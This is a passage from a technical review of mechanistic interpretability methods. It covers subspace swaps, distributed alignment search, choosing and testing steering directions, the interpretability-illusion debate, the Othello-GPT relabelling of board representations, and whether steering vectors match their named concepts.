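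A swap needs two inputs, a base that the experimenter alters and a source that supplies the new component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, motivate it with two prompts that differ only in one yes-or-no feature. There is no shift size to choose, and the component is always one that the network computed itself. A swap can also cover several dimensions. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

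$$h_\text{base} + VV^\top (h_\text{source} - h_\text{base})$$

Swapping a subspace tests whether it carries the concept, but not how the concept's values are arranged within it. For example, swapping a plane works just as well if the values lie around a circle in that plane.

### Learning the subspace to swap

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning which subspace to use. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out, then searches for a subspace that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

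One example is a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". An experimenter can try to change p to 1 by copying activations from the input (1, 1). Copying only the first unit, 0.60, gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer remains "false" when it should be "true". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate, and rotates back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. They now sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true". This second method works because the network encodes p across both units.

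In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable had its value from the source.
2. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network, compare its output with the algorithm's, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

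Lee and colleagues write the swap as

$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - \Pi) R\, h_\text{base} + \Pi R\, h_\text{source}\big]$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, so (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They looked for two variables, each representing whether the objects in one pair match. In a layer with 16 units, interchange accuracy was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. A search over groups of individual units reached only 60%. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

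How strongly such a score supports linearity depends on the number of dimensions. At eight dimensions each, the two subspaces together filled the whole layer. The 88% result is closer to a test of one direction per variable, and extra dimensions closed the remaining gap. In the original method, the researcher must choose $k$ beforehand. A later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns $k$, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to swap.

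A subspace can get a perfect score without storing the concept it was tested for. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split it into two parts that behaved like the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the network seemed to be storing the words there instead of the relation. The same test on the object-matching network gave about 50%, which is chance, so that network did seem to store whether the pair matched.

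### Four sources of directions

The other operations need a direction from somewhere, and researchers mostly get one in four ways.

- **Difference of means:** subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment.
- **Probe weights:** use the weights of a linear probe. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the labels most probable, while a support vector machine, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains, chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.
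- **Principal components:** find the direction along which a set of activations, or of differences between activations, varies most.
- **Training on outputs:** adjust a vector until adding it makes the model produce the desired text. Distributed alignment search also belongs here, because it judges a subspace by the network's answers.

These methods can disagree even when the concept is perfectly linear. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the positive and negative examples each form a bell-shaped cloud. The averages of the two clouds differ by $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within each cloud both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear probe has weights proportional to

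$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.6 \\ -4.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of each cloud. These weights point about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. The second number says nothing about the concept on its own, but it tends to be high when the first number is high for unrelated reasons. Subtracting some of it therefore cancels noise. The first principal component of the positive examples follows that shared noise and points 45 degrees to the other side.

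| Direction | Angle from the difference of means | Accuracy when used to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Best probe, (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% |
| First principal component of positives, (1, 1) | 45°, on the other side | 70% |

For steering, the ranking can change. Adding (2, 0) to the average negative example gives exactly the average positive one. Moving along the probe direction until the first number has risen by 2 also lowers the second number by 1.6. Once one allows for the correlation, only about 3% of real positive examples are as unusual as the result. So the direction that reads the concept best produces a rather odd activation, even though nothing here is non-linear. (Multiplying the probe weights by $\Sigma$ recovers the difference of means, just as the causal inner product turns reading vectors into steering vectors at the last layer.)

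The oddness matters if later layers use the second number for another concept, because shifting along the probe direction then has an off-target effect. If they don't use it, both directions steer the model, though the probe direction needs a larger shift.

### When one direction steers and another does not

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) concluded from both probes and interventions that the difference of means identifies a language model's truth direction better than other linear probing techniques do. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) cites a study of truthfulness with a similar result, in which steering with probe weights worked significantly worse than steering with differences between activations.

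Nguyen and Leng's own experiment compares SAND, their method for finding a direction, with principal component analysis. SAND scales the difference between each pair of contrasting activations to length 1 and adds up the results, which in practice gives almost the same direction as the difference of means. They added 10 units of each direction at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, using the 15 "king" prompts from Park and colleagues' experiment. The SAND direction for female raised the odds of "queen" over "king", and the one for upper case raised the odds of "King" over "king". The principal-component directions lowered these odds in both cases.

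The first two failures may be trivial results of choosing the wrong sign. A principal component has no natural sign, because activations vary equally along $v$ and $-v$, so someone has to pick one. The third failure is harder to explain this way. A French-to-Spanish shift should change neither comparison, but the principal component pushed the model towards upper case. Reversing it would presumably push the model towards lower case, which would also be wrong.

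The same two methods performed much more similarly when used for reading. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, average accuracy over three model sizes was 60.7% with principal components and 62.3% with SAND. The steering experiment used different concepts, but this result fits Xun's finding that good reading directions did not steer.

The difference of means is not always the better choice. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, looked for a sex direction in a vision model trained to recognise individual gorillas. A logistic regression probe scored 0.91 on gorillas it had not seen, while the difference of means scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. They successfully steered the model with the probe direction.

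*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, the only vector method that could compete with fine-tuning was one trained partly on the model's outputs. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than all the other methods. If one direction fails to steer, the method that produced it may be at fault, so the failure is little evidence against linearity until a few other methods have failed too.

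### Layer, position and shift size

The same intervention can work much better at one layer than at another. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 on a standard task, completing sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They trained a single direction to represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. At the last token, swaps along this direction reached an interchange accuracy of about 11% just before layer 8 and about 69% just after it. Swaps along directions at single earlier tokens had almost no effect.

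An experimenter who had tested only layer 7, or only the token "John", would have found no usable direction. Testing every layer and several positions, and reporting all of them, is safer. Nolting and colleagues tested and reported every layer, and found that steering had a meaningful effect only from the middle of the network on. They added the direction at every position in the image, which avoids choosing a position but makes the total change larger.

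Most groups scale their directions to length 1 and then try a range of multiples as the shift size. It helps to compare the multiple with a natural scale, such as the distance between the average positive and negative activations along $v$. In the two-number example above, that distance is 2, so a shift of 20 would be ten times the real difference. The shift size should also be chosen on different inputs from those used to report the result, since picking the best of several values makes any direction look better than it is. AXBENCH split ten instructions per concept into two halves, chose the best multiple on one half and measured its effect on the other.

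### What to measure

The log-odds of two chosen words are the closest of the usual measures to the intervention, and they register small changes. In the task with the two names, GPT-2's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one average about 3.5, or 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues report what share of this a swap removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{log-odds after}}{\text{log-odds before}}$$

Makelov and colleagues measure the share of the log-odds favoring the right name that a swap removes. A value of 0% means no change, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name. Interchange accuracy is stricter, because it counts a swap only if the preferred name changes. The two measures can differ widely. Wu and colleagues point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the log-odds are gone, although the answer is the same and the probability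 has hardly moved. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal. A part that removes half of the log-odds can't reverse the answer alone, but three such parts together could.

Two words can't reveal what happened to the rest of the vocabulary. For that, one can compare the full distributions before and after, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

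$$\sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities before and after the intervention. It is zero only if no probability changed. On its own it can't separate the intended change from side effects, so it works best alongside the log-odds.

Users of steering care about the generated text, but it is less direct evidence about the representation, because each altered word influences all the later ones. In AXBENCH, another language model rates each text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A text that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" would therefore score zero, however strongly it expresses the concept.

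### Controls

A large shift in any direction may change the output, so the usual first control is a shift of the same length in a random direction. In the gorilla experiment, Nolting and colleagues shifted each image's activation towards the opposite sex and checked which other gorilla was then the model's closest match. With a shift size of 16, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the images, compared with fewer than 4% for random directions.

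A random direction is a weak control, however. In a space with 768 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any particular direction that later layers read, so almost any direction derived from real activations might have a larger effect. A stricter control is a direction for an unrelated concept, found by the same method and scaled to the same length.

Neither control is enough for a direction trained on outputs, because the training searches for a direction that produces the desired outputs. A fair comparison is to run the same training on a network that can't have the concept. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise interchange accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

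Off-target effects need their own measurements, chosen before the experiment. For example, an experimenter testing a gender shift can check whether it also changes the odds of "King" over "king", which are the target measurement for a shift towards upper case.

Another check is for off-distribution activations. Nolting and colleagues measured how far each image's final activation lay from its nearest neighbour, and counted a steered image as degraded if it lay further away than 99% of unaltered images did. At a shift size of 16, under 1% of images were degraded in this sense. With much larger shifts nearly all of them were. The same check changed their reading of a second concept. Age was almost as easy to read as sex, with a probe score of 0.89, but steering it had a substantial effect only after many images had already become degraded. Without the check, the two results would have looked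 alike. (It covers only the end of the network, so an activation could still be unusual at the layer where they intervened.)

Finally, the test inputs should differ from the training inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their swaps on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates from those used in training, and found that training with only a few names risked overfitting. Nolting and colleagues kept all photos of some animals out of the training set, since two photos of the same gorilla are hardly independent. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a direction works on quite different inputs, where directions often fail.

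### How a swap can wake a dormant pathway

A swap seems safer than adding a vector, because the new component comes from a real input. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still change behaviour through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and returns $x$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

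The first unit is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the signal. If the base input is $x = 1$ and the source input is $x = 5$, a successful swap changes the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
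| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the combined direction and the source has $5/\sqrt{2}$. All of that difference comes from the first unit, but the swap splits it equally between the first and second units, so the second unit becomes 2. The output layer doubles this and adds the third unit, which is still 1, to get 5. The swap has therefore used information from the disconnected first unit to change the output through the normally dormant second unit. Its output is as good as that of the swap that moved the unit the network really uses. Each component came from a real input, but no input gives the second unit a value of 2.

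Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write which name position to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the right name. They also found that the feed-forward part of layer 8, which lies between the two groups, contributes little. A matrix turns its 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after it, then repeated each swap without the causally disconnected part of the direction. For the residual stream, where no direction is wholly disconnected, they removed the part that has no effect on the three main copying heads.

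| What they swapped | Share of log-odds removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

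Swapping the entire hidden layer slightly helped the model get the right answer, but swapping a single direction within it removed nearly half of the log-odds. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part, as in the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect and had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the copying heads were most sensitive. The researchers had computed that second direction without training on the answers.

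They expect this to be common. It requires only one direction in the hidden layer that varies with the feature and another that can change the output in the right way. Almost any feed-forward layer between the writing and reading heads should have both. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to represent the names' positions.

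The training objective of distributed alignment search depends only on outputs, so it doesn't stop activity that has no effect on behaviour from ending up in the subspace that the experimenter swaps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) nonetheless describes the method as setting aside a separate subspace for such activity.

### The reply, and what remains

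Wu and colleagues, who include all five inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in their reply. Their main argument is that removing the disconnected part also rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), isn't perpendicular to every direction that leaves the output unchanged. Changes along (0, −1, 2), for example, don't affect the output because the effects of the second and third units cancel. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

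The size of that loss depends on whether the leftover vector, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled to length 1. The calculation doesn't rescale it, and the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then keeps 40% of its effect while the genuine one keeps 20%. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling, which brings the output back to 5, so nothing is lost. But the suspicious direction then keeps its full effect too, because in this network the leftover of every direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Either way, the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in the example that introduced the problem, so Wu and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

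They also argue that the situation is ordinary, because activations vary however the inputs make them vary, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. They show that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can swap the "illusory" direction with the genuine one. But they answer that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, and these seem to do different jobs. They also grant that the feed-forward layer might contain two real signals that cancel each other, but they think this is unlikely to be widespread because the effect appears even with random weights.

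Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. On the names task, they regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had also reported directions in a larger model that changed recalled facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce the source's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably fail on any other fact.

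Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got nearly the same results, about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. The 4% weakens the claim that a swap in GPT-2 can pass for a real success, since few people would mistake so small an effect for one. In the toy network, however, a swap succeeds completely without touching the unit that normally carries the signal. A successful swap therefore shows that a subspace can control the output, but further evidence is needed to show that the network ordinarily uses it.

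Some of that evidence is easy to collect. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information around the intervention at that position, and checking which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it. Swapping the component's whole activation is also informative. If that doesn't have the intended effect but swapping only along the direction does, the direction is suspicious.

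Steering by addition needs these checks even more, because it can change the output through a unit that carries no information about the input. The dormant unit of the toy network never varies, so a swap along it alone has no effect, but adding 2 to it changes an output of 1 to 5.

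## Whether the direction stands for the named concept

Steering a network with a "sentiment direction" tests two hypotheses at once, that the network uses this vector and that the vector represents sentiment. If nothing happens, either hypothesis may be wrong. If the output changes as hoped, the vector may still represent something else that usually accompanies sentiment.

Badly chosen vectors are fairly common. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to the layers and token positions used to extract the vector. A wrong name is harder to notice, because experimenters usually try several vectors but only one name. The best-documented example of a wrong name comes from the network trained on Othello.

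### Black and white discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. One move can change discs far away, and the same disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", without the rules or the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still made only 0.02% illegal predictions.

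To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer mislabeled only 1.7% at the trained network's best layer, but about 25% on the untrained network. This difference suggests that the probe wasn't just computing the board from the moves itself, because such a probe should have done well on both networks.

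They then tested whether the network used this information. They chose a disc and adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the non-linear probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise take in unedited information. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

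Non-linear probes had worked where linear ones failed, and interventions guided by the non-linear probe had changed the network's moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded from this evidence that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### The current player's discs

Neel Nanda doubted it and spent about 20 hours looking inside the same network. The clue, described in Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was a hidden unit in layer 5. On odd-numbered moves it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the reverse. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player about to move.

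Nanda then trained separate linear probes for black and white on odd moves and on even moves, and both sets were nearly perfect. The two sets of directions were almost exact opposites, which explains why a single probe for all moves had failed.

The arithmetic is short. Let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

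$$c = t \cdot m$$

Suppose the network stores $t$ and $m$ along two directions. A linear probe can only compute $am + bt$ plus a constant. A positive $a$ gives the right colour on black's turns and the wrong one on white's. If all four combinations of $t$ and $m$ are equally common, the best fit for a probe that outputs probabilities is $a = b = 0$, so its colour predictions are no better than chance. The probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board on average. If it classifies all of those correctly and gets the colour right on half of the rest, its accuracy is 53 + 47/2, or about 76%. The measured accuracies, roughly 75% in one study and 80% in the other, are close to this.

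A non-linear probe can multiply $t$ by $m$, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do something similar. That would also explain why their interventions worked. The slope of $tm$ with respect to $m$ is $t$, so following the probe's slope towards "black" pushes $m$ up on black's turns and down on white's turns, which is the correct edit each time. The network could have stored ownership along a straight line, with the non-linear step occurring only in the probe.

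Nanda first tried interventions in a few case studies. Reversing the ownership component after layer 4 made the expected moves legal, but some positions needed a larger multiple or an edit at layer 3 instead, and the newly legal moves tended to remain less probable than the others. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the interventions systematically. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the first layer and 99.6% at the best one. The researchers edited a square by adding a multiple of the matching probe direction to the activation at each layer.

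| Edit | Method | Errors without intervention | Errors after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | Steps guided by the non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | Steps guided by the non-linear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | Adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | Adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

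The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to matter, so plain addition did as well as the elaborate procedure once the vector had the right label. The measure is also demanding, because the network has to predict a particular set of moves for each edited board. A shift that merely disrupted the network would not produce those predictions, and any side effect on another square would usually show up as an error.

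The result depended on editing enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that otherwise later layers may use information written before the edit, or may undo its effect. An experimenter who had the right label but edited only one layer might therefore have seen a weak effect and concluded that the label was wrong. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, also finds that a linear intervention at certain layers changes the predicted moves, and that the board representation develops and comes into use about halfway through the network.

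### When relabelling is legitimate

If researchers can always blame a failed linear test on the label, no experiment can refute the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that predicts gravitational forces contains a unit whose activation equals that square. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, and both would be describing the network correctly.

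The Othello relabelling is better supported than that. Anyone can work out which discs are "mine" from the rules of the game, without looking at an activation, so the label was not made to fit the result. It also suits the task, since the rules stay the same when black and white are swapped. According to the blog post, Chris Olah predicted before Nanda's result that the non-linear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation to be truly non-linear. Olah had not said which labels would work, so his prediction supports the general idea of linearity more than this choice of labels.

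Other parts of the network also fit the new label. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network had a second copy of the board. Its linear probes for ownership were 99.4% accurate after layer 5. When the researchers removed the probe directions from the activations and trained new linear probes on what remained, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. That layer therefore had no second linear copy, though a linear probe would not have detected a non-linear one.

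"Mine" and "yours" may not be the only good labels. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs from the activations cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. So two directions with different names can control much the same behaviour, although the "flipped" direction did so less precisely. The label for a single square may also combine two concepts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives each square and each owner its own vector, and combines a square with an owner by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. On this account, 64 square vectors and 3 owner vectors generate all 192 separate probe directions.

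Lee and colleagues are right to count the result with black and white as a failure for that definition of the feature, but it did not show that the variable the network uses was non-linear. To defend a linear account after such a failure, a researcher needs to propose a specific new label, define it independently of the activations, and test it on new inputs with a measure it could fail.

### Correct answers or likely answers

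In the Othello experiments, the wrong label made a linear representation look non-linear. A steering experiment can also succeed when the label is wrong, if the named concept and the one the direction represents usually occur together.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions named for correctness, safety and social bias track something other than those concepts. Language models often assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to a wrong one. A direction computed from correct and wrong answers may therefore track which answer the model already assigns a higher probability, rather than correctness itself.

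Their central quantity is an answer's mass, which is the total probability of all the texts that give that answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$,

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \text{ gives } a} P(y \mid q)$$

where $y$ runs over the possible continuations. Asked for 7 times 8, a model might write "56" with probability 0.5, "The answer is 56" with probability 0.2, and "54" with probability 0.3. The mass of 56 is then 0.7 and that of 54 is 0.3. (The "basin" in the title is the set of texts that lead to the same answer.) For open-ended questions, Yu and colleagues estimate the mass by sampling many responses. For multiple-choice questions they use the probabilities of the option letters and average over different orders of the options.

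The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, one direction should track how concentrated the mass is, measured by the sum of the squared masses. This sum is 0.58 in the example and would be 1 if a single answer had all the mass. After an answer, another direction should track how much mass that answer has compared with the other answers. Yu and colleagues separately predict that steering along the second direction helps whichever answer already had the most mass.

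We can tell a correctness direction from a likelihood direction by how each changes the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one. In a simple case, adding a correctness vector raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, such as 0.5, while adding a likelihood vector strengthens whichever preference the model already has, for example by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5.

| Starting log-odds of the correct answer | After a push towards correctness | After a push towards the likelier answer |
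|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

We can't use the first row to tell the two accounts apart. We need questions on which the model leans towards a wrong answer, and those may be a minority in an ordinary test set.

Yu and colleagues ran this comparison on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, using two sets of questions: BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which tests judgements about safety. For each set, they computed a vector as the average difference between correct and wrong answers and added it in the middle layers. Each vector was built to favour correct answers, but adding it gave the larger boost to whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong.

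Steering effects also differ between inputs for other reasons, but here a quantity measured before the intervention predicts which way the effect will go. This resembles Othello, where a fixed "mine" vector pushes a disc towards black on half the moves and towards white on the other half.

### How far the reversal goes

The steering experiment covered one model and two sets of questions. The probing experiments covered more.

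| Experiment | Models | Questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with one fixed vector | Gemma-3-4B | BBQ, SafetyBench | Favours whichever answer began likelier |
| Correctness probes, trained where correct answers are likelier or where they are less likely | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Gemma-3-4B and 12B | ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ, SafetyBench | Above the baseline in the first case, below it in the second, in all 12 combinations |
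| Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers | The same four | ARC-Challenge, SafetyBench | Beat the baseline at picking correct answers |

The baseline picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In the middle experiment, both kinds of probe learned from the same labels, with "correct" as the positive class, and differed only in their training questions.

In the last experiment, the probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which of the two had more mass. On ARC-Challenge they still selected the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. Finding a direction that selects correct answers evidently does not require training on the contrast between right and wrong.

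There are reasons not to conclude that these models have no direction for correctness. The steering vectors came entirely from questions on which the correct answer was already likelier, so in their source data the two concepts coincided. Suppose that being correct contributes a vector $c$ to an answer's activation and being likelier contributes $u$. The average difference between correct and wrong answers is then

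$$v_\text{agree} = c + u, \qquad v_\text{conflict} = c - u$$

for questions where the labels and the likelihoods agree and questions where they conflict. If $u$ is much longer than $c$, the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues found such opposites on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but in a plot of only two dimensions, chosen because the activations varied most along them. A small $c$ could lie outside that plane. Averaging the two vectors cancels $u$ and leaves $c$, so steering with the average would be a more direct test for a separate correctness direction.

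One of their own results suggests that the probes detect something besides how likely an answer is. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reason through school maths problems and trained probes on its answers. The probe trained where correct answers were more likely picked a correct response for 78.7% of the test problems, and the probe trained where they were less likely did so for 70.7%. If the second probe had only learned to prefer unlikely answers, it should have done much worse, at least on problems that the model usually solves.

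It is also unclear whether the direction stands for answer mass itself. A model that gives one wrong answer more probability than another may in some sense represent it as more plausible, so the direction could stand for plausibility, with answer mass as a consequence. Prompts that ask for a false answer would help separate the two, because the most likely output would no longer be the most plausible claim. The result is not evidence against linearity in either case, because Yu and colleagues' account is also linear and differs in which concept it assigns to the direction.

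### Matching steering vectors with autoencoder features

Another way to check the label is to compare the vector with an independent list of the model's concepts. Sparse autoencoders can provide one, since many of the directions they learn, called features, respond to something people can recognise.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Shukla tested statistically whether steering vectors encode their named concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, breaking it down with an autoencoder should recover the feature for that concept more often than chance. The test covered 950 concepts from AXBENCH and CryptoBench, a computer security collection, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts. The rate did not differ significantly from chance for any of the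 20 combinations of method and layer.

Of the 950 concepts, 0.4% is about four. A common autoencoder size is 16,384 features, and picking 20 of them at random for each concept would include the right one for about one concept in 950.

Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Shukla interprets this as a mismatch between the vectors' effects and what they represent, and recommends testing both together.

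### Whether the features are a fair standard

However, the autoencoder may be at fault. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) had already found two problems with decomposing steering vectors this way in the same model.

An autoencoder computes the strengths of its features from a vector $v$ as

$$f(v) = \sigma(Wv + b)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a fixed list of offsets, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. It learns $b$ from ordinary activations, which are much longer than a typical steering vector. For a short $v$, the offsets can therefore outweigh everything else. Mayne and colleagues tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and with a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same. The top one had a strength of 95 for the corrigibility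 vector and 89 for the zeros, so that part of the decomposition contained almost no information about corrigibility.

Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, and the offsets exist partly to cancel it. Subtracting one average from another removes that component, and scaling the result doesn't restore it.

The other problem is that a steering vector can work by suppressing features as well as by adding them, but the autoencoder doesn't allow negative strengths. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were stronger on the side without the behaviour. The autoencoder gives these features a strength of zero, and it may give other features a positive strength in their place. One suppressed feature had a cosine of −0.82 with another feature, which appeared in the decomposition even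 though it was hardly ever active in the examples.

These problems could well explain part of Shukla's result, including the prominence of formatting features. Comparing with chance or with random vectors helps expose false matches, but it can't recover a true match that the offsets or the missing negative values have hidden. Mayne and colleagues propose separately decomposing the activations with and without the behaviour, then subtracting the results. This would keep the inputs ordinary and allow negative values.

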